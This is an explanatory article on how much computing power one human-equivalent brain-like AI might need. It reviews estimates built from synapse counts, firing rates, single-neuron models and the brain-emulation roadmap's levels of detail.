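# How much computing power it would take to run one human-equivalent brain-like AI

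## What does it mean to run one human-equivalent brain-like AI?

A brain-like AI is a hypothetical AI built on the principles by which the human brain learns and controls behavior. It would keep learning while it operates, as people do, but its programmers would not need to copy individual brain cells. One copy of it means a single running instance with its own memory and train of thought. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computing hardware one copy would need to think as well and as fast as a person. The amount determines whether a copy needs a data center or can run on a home computer. Governments could plausibly monitor a limited number of large data centers, but monitoring computers in private homes would be much harder.

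Much of the discussion goes back to three works. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) surveyed what it would take to reproduce an entire brain in software in *Whole Brain Emulation*, often called the brain emulation roadmap. The report grew out of a May 2007 workshop held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that wanted to know when AI systems might match human abilities. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) asked whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human mental ability, could run on a gaming PC, largely because of what that would imply for regulating AGI.

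### Running and training

Training creates an AI system by adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned. Running the system means using it once it is trained. The two can require vastly different amounts of computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that labels photographs. It performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture, and its training took roughly a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, played about five million games during training. An estimate of runtime compute, the computing power needed to run a finished AI, therefore does not establish how much computation it would take to create one.

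The line between training and running is less clear for a brain. People learn all day, so the computation needed to run a brain-like AI has to cover a good deal of learning as well as thinking. The gap between the computation used for training and for running also seems much smaller in people than in AI. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain then performs in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes offers no firm explanation for the difference. The human figure leaves out evolution, which shaped the newborn's brain before any learning began, and people disagree about how much that omission matters.

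### What a FLOP measures

The usual unit of computation in this field is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation, as a string of digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

The quantities are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, where the exponent is the number of zeros after the 1. The V100, a data-center graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations per second. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly 4,000 times as many. Published estimates for the brain differ by many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

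FLOP/s measures how fast a computer does arithmetic, but the computer must also store information and move it to where the arithmetic happens. When data arrive late, the arithmetic units sit idle. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation in which storing the strengths of all the connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes. That was more than Izhikevich had, so the program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and communication to keep the arithmetic units busy, and warns that nobody can tell from a FLOP/s estimate alone which real machine would do the job. For a single copy, memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic.

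Using FLOPs as the unit assumes only that a computer performing enough of them, in the right order, can carry out the same mental tasks as the brain, even if the brain itself does not perform floating-point arithmetic. Some philosophers and scientists reject this assumption, but it is widely shared, and every estimate of this kind depends on it.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialized for sending and receiving signals. It receives most of its input on branching extensions called dendrites and sends its output along a single long fiber called the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage difference between the inside and outside of the cell. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps briefly in what is called a spike.

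The spike travels down the axon to its many endings, each of which meets another cell at a junction called a synapse. There it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which drift across a gap of about 20 nanometers and slightly raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Modelers often represent the expected size of this effect as a single number called the synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights, and those changes are a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning.

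Most attempts to count the brain's operations start with the arrival of one spike at one synapse, which Carlsmith calls a spike through a synapse. Each spike reaches all the synapses along an axon's branches, so these events greatly outnumber spikes. The brain also has other ways of signaling. Some chemicals diffuse slowly and affect whole groups of cells, some neurons pass current directly to their neighbors, and glia, non-neuronal cells about as numerous as neurons, appear to play some part in processing information.

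The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that makes up a tenth of its volume, and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the total to a study of four male brains, a sample so small that the data support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study Goriely found, of five elderly women, points to between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

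This hardly matters for estimates of computing power, because the whole range spans less than a factor of two. The uncertainty about the number of synapses matters more. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates for the whole brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the best count, 164 trillion give or take 17 percent, covers only the neocortex, the largest part of the cerebral cortex. A calculation that multiplies by the number of synapses therefore has the same tenfold uncertainty.

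The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith found most estimates between 10 and 20 watts, while *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a review article, gives 15 to 25. One V100 chip draws 300 watts. But the brain is living tissue, so its power use is not an estimate of how much electricity a computer would need to do the same work.

### Three ways to match a brain

"Matching the brain" can mean simulating its biology, reproducing its algorithm in efficient code, or doing its tasks by any means available. Each can require a very different number of FLOP/s, even for the same brain.

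Byrnes illustrates the point with old video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console, generally ran at about 3 megahertz, or three million clock ticks per second. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to make its games playable, with a few patches for particular titles. A programmer who later tried to imitate the console perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the console's clock rate. Simulating individual transistors takes even more computing power. In 2011, a program that simulated every transistor of early arcade machines could not run even Pong, a game from 1972, at normal speed on the fastest computers of the day. Someone who only wanted a similar game could write a new one without imitating the old hardware.

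One way to run a brain-like AI is to simulate the brain's biology. The program tracks the brain's parts, which might be neurons, stretches of dendrite or single molecules, and the computing power it needs rises steeply with the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causal processes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail, as well as its outward behavior. They contrast it with a language model trained on a person's diary, which might imitate the diarist's style convincingly but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. Nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation must include, so the computing power it would need is also unknown.

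Building a brain-like AI means reproducing the brain's algorithm, which involves working out the principles by which the brain learns and thinks, then writing code for them that suits computer chips. Byrnes compares this to multiplying numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip transistor by transistor, which is slower by orders of magnitude. Byrnes expects a large saving in computation for the same reason if someone understands the brain's methods well enough to skip simulating neurons. It seems right that there would be a saving, but its size is a guess until someone has that understanding.

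It is also unclear what would count as *the* brain's algorithm. Carlsmith considers the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor, running Donkey Kong. A programmer who wanted to run the game "the way the 6502 does it" could copy the transistors, only the logic gates, or only the processor's overall layout. Each version could arguably be called the chip's own method, and each needs a different number of operations. This ambiguity arises even though engineers designed the 6502 and understand it completely. The choice is harder for the brain, and two experts Carlsmith consulted, Chris Eliasmith and Rosa Cao, held that no single description of its computations is privileged.

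An AI that only has to do the brain's tasks doesn't have to work like the brain, and some tasks may then take much less computation. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a chip does it in one FLOP. Chess is a less extreme example. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has remarked that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can play better than any human. Byrnes found this plausible on a rough comparison, since a superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. But evolution did not shape human brains for arithmetic or chess, so these examples may overstate the machine's advantage. Carlsmith regards recognizing objects by sight, which our ancestors needed to find food and avoid predators, as a fairer test.

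A sufficiently faithful simulation of the brain's biology would also run the brain's algorithm, and the algorithm would perform the tasks. The minimum computation needed therefore stays the same or falls as the requirement loosens from simulating the biology, to running the algorithm, to performing the tasks by any method. Much of the disagreement in the literature is about how far it falls.

### Enough, but not necessarily the least

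Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. The resulting estimates are amounts that would suffice with the right software. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge across a river when the only such bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks. You can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer, and you can't find out how many by counting the bricks in the existing bridge.

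Now suppose the old bridge is made of steel. We can't say how many bricks are "equivalent" to it until we specify what the bricks should match, such as its strength, its weight or the traffic it can carry. Carlsmith thinks that talk of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has the same problem. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing capacity of whole civilizations in brain-equivalents, acknowledges this and uses the brain-equivalent as a convenient unit, without claiming that a given number of FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

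The phrase "given the right software" is an important condition, because the hardware for a human-equivalent AI could exist long before anyone knew how to program or train one.

It is harder to show that an amount of computation is necessary than that it is enough. A single working method shows that it is enough, but showing that it is necessary means ruling out every better method, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might still be evidence about the minimum, because he expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and take up most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea. If it is correct, a machine able to do everything a person can do would need not much less computation than the brain, even if there are shortcuts for some tasks, such as chess.

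### How capable is "human-equivalent"?

Carlsmith's standard is the performance of a generic human brain, judged by its inputs and outputs. Examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, taking a week or less to review a paper submitted to *Nature*, and earning a perfect score on new Putnam mathematics competition problems in six hours. The system need not combine the best performances of every human who ever lived, be conscious, or continue the identity of a particular person.

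Byrnes counts an AI as human-equivalent if it can invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann could. Von Neumann was a 20th-century mathematician who also helped found computing and game theory. Byrnes's estimate is for a mature version, about three years after the method for building such an AI becomes widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient. The first working version might need far more hardware.

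A more demanding standard for human equivalence does not necessarily require more computing power. Byrnes suspects that a very large language model might pass a less demanding test by brute force, using more computation than an efficient AI of von Neumann's ability. Von Neumann had a human brain, and Carlsmith treats human brains as roughly alike for this purpose because their sizes vary by about a factor of two at most. An estimate based on neurons and synapses should therefore be much the same for an average person and an exceptional scientist. The standard matters far more to an estimate based on an existing AI system, because someone must judge how far that system is from matching the chosen person.

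## How many operations per second follow from counting synapses and spikes?

Most published estimates of the brain's computation multiply the number of synapses in the brain by how often a spike arrives at each one and by how many operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one arrival. Carlsmith lists nine versions of this calculation from 1989 to 2017, with totals between about 10¹² and 10¹⁷ operations per second. These estimates differ mostly in their inputs and use nearly the same method, so the number of estimates in this range is weak evidence that the range is right. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as its central figure for one brain, but it takes that value from earlier literature.

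Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" is far more detailed. Carlsmith reasons that events inside a cell can affect thought or behavior only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced every cell's signals could therefore leave out most of the chemistry behind them. Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed to transmit spikes across synapses, determine whether each neuron fires, model learning, and reproduce the brain's other signals, then adds the estimates together.

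### How often spikes reach synapses

Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 for each of its roughly 10¹¹ neurons. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. The count of 164 trillion is near the bottom of this range, but it covers only the neocortex.

Firing rates are harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use averages of 1 to 10. Carlsmith gives more weight to the brain's energy supply, which limits firing because a cell uses energy after every spike to pump charged atoms back across its membrane. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about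 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When Lennie chose inputs that all understated the energy each spike uses, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

Recording methods may explain why measured rates are often higher than this. Electrodes pick up active cells more easily than quiet ones, and by one estimate more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, combined several kinds of evidence to estimate a rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith rounds this to 0.1 to 1.

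Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ spikes through synapses per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁵. Carlsmith points out that many earlier authors assumed faster firing, in some cases 100 spikes per second, which alone raises the total at least a hundredfold. Byrnes uses lower inputs than Carlsmith. Multiplying two averages also assumes that busy neurons have no more outgoing synapses than quiet ones. If they have more, the true count is higher.

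### What one synapse has to compute

In the simplest model, a computer can reproduce a spike's arrival by adding the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. This takes one addition, so Carlsmith's low figure is one FLOP per spike through a synapse.

The addition doesn't need to be very precise. One study found that synapses can store at least 4.7 bits of information, and other estimates are lower. A neuron's voltage may carry six or seven meaningful bits. Carlsmith guesses that arithmetic with 8-bit numbers would be enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP. Using fewer bits per number lets chips do more operations per second.

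Real synapses are more complicated. The effect of a spike rises and fades over several milliseconds as channels in the receiving cell open and close, and the shape of that pulse can influence when the cell fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 40 FLOPs for modeling the pulse. Synapses are also unreliable. A spike triggers the release of neurotransmitter less than 10 percent of the time at some synapses and more than 90 percent of the time at others. Simulating this randomness probably takes little computation, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might use it in complex ways. Carlsmith sets the high figure at 100 FLOPs, which covers Sarpeshkar's estimate and leaves some room for anything else the model omits.

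| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOPs per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for transmission | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The last multiplier, the number of FLOPs per spike, is the least certain because it depends on which details of a synapse matter to thinking, and nobody knows how to measure that. Carlsmith's figure of 100 is one engineer's estimate with a margin added for uncertainty. By contrast, better microscopy can settle the number of synapses, and the brain's energy supply limits the firing rate.

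The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, even if no spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, each of which may take several FLOPs. Carlsmith sees this constant updating as a feature of those programs that better engineering could remove. That is plausible if nothing important changes at a synapse between spikes.

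### Deciding when to fire

Combining a neuron's inputs and determining whether it fires can take as many operations as transmission across its synapses, even though there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. This is because Carlsmith counts work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less, while many neuron models update the whole cell at least a thousand times a second.

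The computing power needed for firing decisions depends on the neuron model. Many artificial neural networks use simple units that add up their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. Doing this last step 100 times a second for 10¹¹ neurons takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. Izhikevich designed a more lifelike model that reproduces many known firing patterns, such as a neuron's tendency to slow down under steady stimulation. It takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the flow of charged atoms through the membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than necessary and uses it as the high end. His range for firing decisions is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same as for synaptic transmission.

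Experimental support for simple models is mixed. Wulfram Gerstner and Richard Naud reported in 2009 that a model with a firing threshold predicted about 90 percent of the spiking of a neuron in a living animal's visual pathway. A similar model predicted only about 60 percent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, tested in a dish. Many such experiments inject current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, where much of the complexity may lie. Nobody can yet record all the inputs to one neuron in a living brain.

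It is also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be, because a model could match most of a neuron's spikes and still miss the ones that matter. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

The evidence is easier to interpret when researchers know what a circuit does. About 30 neurons in a crustacean's stomach produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, and Hodgkin–Huxley-type models that ignore the shape of the cells reproduce those rhythms well. Very different settings for the neurons and synapses give nearly the same rhythm, so a program probably doesn't need to copy any one animal's settings exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to capture how smoothly the circuit moves from one rhythm to another. Success with small circuits may also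 be weak evidence about the cortex, if researchers succeeded because those circuits are simple.

### Learning and slower signals

The estimate of computing power for a brain-like AI also has to include learning. Carlsmith calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the method, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns.

Existing theories give some examples of how much computation learning might take. Hebbian rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it joins, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, adjusts each weight according to its contribution to an error, and roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more complex model of a synapse, with several internal variables that change at different speeds, which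 may help it learn new things without losing old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this model takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with one variable.

Growing new connections probably adds little computation because it happens rarely. Adult mice gain and lose only about 3 to 5 percent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, over two weeks. Carlsmith settles on 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse for all forms of learning, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Several experts found an estimate of this size reasonable.

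The figure could be much too low. If every synapse had to update its learning variables each millisecond, even one FLOP per update would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, which greatly outnumber synapses. Carlsmith replies that we shouldn't expect learning to need that much computing power just because we can't rule it out. That seems fair, but the estimate still depends on learning methods that people have already thought of, and the brain may use a different one.

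Carlsmith expects the brain's remaining signals to add little to the computation required. Neuropeptides, for example, are signaling molecules that spread through the space between cells. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them, and the packet affects a population of cells. A program could therefore update these signals much less often than spikes, and with less spatial detail.

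The case is less clear for astrocytes, which are star-shaped glia. They can detect activity at a single synapse, and some respond within a few hundred milliseconds. In zebrafish, they track evidence that the animal's actions are failing and then trigger a change in behavior. But many of their signals take seconds, and the brain has only about as many glia of all types as neurons. Carlsmith therefore doubts that they would change the total much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* argues instead that dendrites and then slower chemical and glial processes raise the estimate by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's position seems better supported for the slower processes, although a large number of them could still add up.

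Transmission, firing decisions and learning each come to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Adding the three estimates gives a total only three times as large as each one, which makes little difference to a range that already spans a factor of 10,000.

### How confident is Carlsmith?

Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything a human brain can do, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 percent. These probabilities also draw on other methods, including an argument from the physical limits of computing on the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith finds the reasons to go below the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s stronger than the reasons to go above it.

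The probabilities are one careful person's judgment, not a consensus. Carlsmith's academic background is in philosophy, and the more than 30 experts who helped were not a representative sample. They were chosen partly for their relevant knowledge and willingness to talk, and some were recommended by others. Carlsmith admits that this probably favored people who expect the brain's work to take fewer FLOP/s.

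The experts also had different starting assumptions. Some started from a simple model that had worked and asked for evidence that it left out something important. Others started from the full complexity of the biology and asked for evidence that a program could safely ignore any of it. With so little evidence, the starting point can largely determine the answer. Many said that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, how people were trained, or wanting their own research to matter.

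### Does a single neuron compute as much as a deep network?

Critics of low estimates argue that a neuron does far more than add up its inputs. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and the combined effect of inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, allowed 1,000 calculations per spike through a synapse to cover such interactions, which gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

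Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that the branching shape of dendrites limits this extra computation. If a neuron adds 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear step, such as a threshold, that takes 10 FLOPs, the total is 1,010 FLOPs. If the dendrites instead have 10 branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Even a neuron with as many branches as inputs would need only about 11 times as many FLOPs as the simple one.

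This argument is incomplete because it compares the computation needed for one complete update of the neuron, whereas Carlsmith's transmission budget covers only spikes that arrive. If a program had to recalculate every branch each millisecond, a neuron with 100 or 1,000 branches could need 100 or 1,000 times as many operations as that budget allows.

The neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure the complexity of one cell directly. They fed random patterns of input spikes to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, then trained an artificial network to predict the neuron's voltage and output spikes at each millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell body's voltage and predicted spikes very accurately.

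Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose response to a signal also depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed that effect from the simulated cell, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the large network would need. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers add about 3.4 million more. Rounding the total up to 10 million per millisecond, and counting each multiplication and addition separately, gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

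Carlsmith did not treat this as strong evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might do the same job. A system can also be hard to predict without doing much useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do everything a supercomputer can.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, modeled the same simulated cell to the same standard of spike prediction with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. Their model has a set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. At every step, a small neural network combines the new inputs with the current memories and updates them. A second version, which first adds up neighboring inputs on the same dendritic branch, needed only about 8,000 parameters.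 The earlier network was probably so large partly because it had no such memory and had to work from a window of past inputs each time.

This result weakens the case for 10²¹ FLOP/s but does not show that the neuron is simple. Spieler and colleagues found that an accurate fit required between 10 and 20 memory units, many more than typical neuron models have. Accuracy also fell sharply when they removed the layer that combines inputs nonlinearly.

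If each parameter in the smaller, 8,000-parameter model takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, as in the network of Beniaguev and colleagues, one neuron would take about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s and the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons would take nearly 2 × 10¹⁸. That is about a thousandth of the earlier total but still well above Carlsmith's range. This rough estimate treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, although most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. The 16 billion neurons of the cortex alone would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, only slightly above the top of the range.

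Even this smaller figure could be too low or too high. Both teams fitted their models to a simulated neuron, which may leave out things that real neurons do. But thinking may not require predicting every spike to the millisecond. The 8,000-parameter version also depended on information about which inputs were neighbors, and it performed worse when Spieler and colleagues left that information out. Neither calculation includes the computing needed for learning.

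Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do much more than simple models allow. Christiano was very skeptical that it would work. Spieler and colleagues trained a version of their artificial neuron to add pairs of spoken digits, but that version had 186,000 parameters, far more than they needed to match the cortical cell. They also used a training method that is unlikely to exist in the brain, and they warn against drawing direct conclusions about what living neurons can learn.

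### Average and maximum firing rates

In August 2025, Ma and Guo published a much higher estimate in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, putting the brain's computing power between 86 petaFLOPS and 1.72 exaFLOPS, or 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Their method is close to Carlsmith's. They treat each spike as the result of adding up the neuron's inputs, which takes about one FLOP per synapse, or 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike. They multiply this by 86 billion neurons and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second per neuron.

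The firing rate accounts for almost all of the difference. After each spike, a neuron cannot fire again for up to about a millisecond, a pause called the refractory period. Ma and Guo divide one second by the length of that pause to get the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire. They describe the result as a maximum, and it would apply only if every neuron fired at that rate all the time. Lennie calculates that an average of less than two spikes per second per neuron would use up the brain's whole energy supply.

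With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same formula gives about 9 × 10¹² to 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This nearly matches Carlsmith's figure for synaptic transmission, which assumes one FLOP per spike through a synapse, so the 2025 estimate is not independent evidence that the brain needs more computing power.

Ma and Guo's abstract gives a still higher figure, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, from a separate calculation. They estimate how much information the brain could store, then how many operations it would take to process all of it every 50 milliseconds. Their storage estimate assumes that differences in the timing of neural activity carry information down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which they take as the physical limit. They acknowledge that nobody knows the real limit for neurons. The most precise spike timing that Carlsmith cites, from animals' sensory systems, is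 a fraction of a millisecond, so this higher figure deserves very little weight.

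## How much computing power does simulating the brain's biology take?

Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s assumes that a program can leave out most of what happens inside a cell. If some of that chemistry turns out to matter to thinking, the program has to simulate it, and the computing power needed depends on the level of detail required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for each level in their 2008 roadmap.

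### From groups of neurons to single molecules

The roadmap has eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list by John Fiala, who attended the 2007 workshop. The two coarsest treat the brain as a set of connected modules or regions, and the finest simulates quantum interactions between molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing power needed for the eight levels in between. They also estimated the year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power for each, using both the trend in supercomputers and a slower trend in commodity computers.

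| Level | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
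| Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| Distribution of complexes | Also where they sit in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| Single molecules | Position and motion of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, specialists considered the spiking network, electrophysiology and metabolome levels the most plausible, which implies 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might have to include protein complexes, but that later ones could mostly omit them once researchers understood the basics. The poll is weak evidence, and even the estimates for these middle levels differ by a factor of ten million.

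Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behavior can be predicted without modeling its smaller details. In a laser, for example, atoms interact with light in complicated ways, but a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict the beam. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones goes wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level of detail, and they say that emulation would be infeasible if it did not.

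Simulating the brain at the level of single molecules would be impractical even if that were the right level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of individual atoms usually cover a few billionths of a second or less, while an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. They consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

### Building one of the estimates

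The electrophysiology estimate starts with 10¹¹ neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom divide each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, which are stretches of cell short enough to have nearly the same voltage throughout. That is roughly one compartment per synapse. Each compartment has about ten changing quantities, and the program recalculates them every tenth of a millisecond, at a cost of about 1,000 FLOPs:

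10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ FLOPs × 10⁴ steps per second = 10²² FLOP/s

This total seems too high. The roadmap gives 1,000 FLOPs as the computation for a whole millisecond, which contains ten steps. That agrees with Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which the roadmap also quotes. On this reading, the total should be 10²¹. The spiking network entry is too low, because 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10¹⁹, and the table has 10¹⁸.

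Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers "quite debatable" and point out that a tenfold change in them moves their dates by only about five years. But the two corrections together shrink the gap between a spiking network and full electrophysiology from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. Adding the electrical detail inside each cell may therefore multiply the computing power needed by less than the table suggests.

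### The million-dollar machine

The supercomputer trend implied that a $1 million machine could simulate the brain at the spiking network level in 2019, but no such machine appeared. At the V100's 2020 price, $1 million bought 100 chips with a combined peak of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the table's figure for that level. El Capitan exceeds that figure, at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a complete supercomputer at $600 million.

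The commodity trend underestimated progress. It implied that $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2023, but the same money bought ten times as much with V100s in 2020. This somewhat overstates the V100's advantage, since the chip reaches its peak speed only with 16-bit numbers. Still, a million-dollar spiking network machine will probably arrive between the two forecast dates, 2019 and 2042.

Sandberg and Bostrom also considered a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion to spend, which moves the spiking network dates to about 2008 on the faster trend and 2023 on the slower one. The slower trend was about right. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the raw speed the roadmap lists for a spiking network, in the 2020s. The fastest on the June 2026 TOP500 ranking, China's LineShine, reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without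 GPUs* (2026).

### Sixteen orders of magnitude in the literature

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. AI Impacts copied many of them from an appendix to the roadmap, and warned that it had not reviewed them and that some did not look credible.

The highest estimate, by Jack Tuszynski, comes from microtubules, the protein tubes that help a cell keep its shape. He treats every building block of every tube as a bit that can switch within nanoseconds. His estimate is relevant only if the brain computes with these tubes, and the mainstream account of neurons and synapses gives no reason to expect that. At the low end, Ralph Merkle scaled up from the retina to get 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

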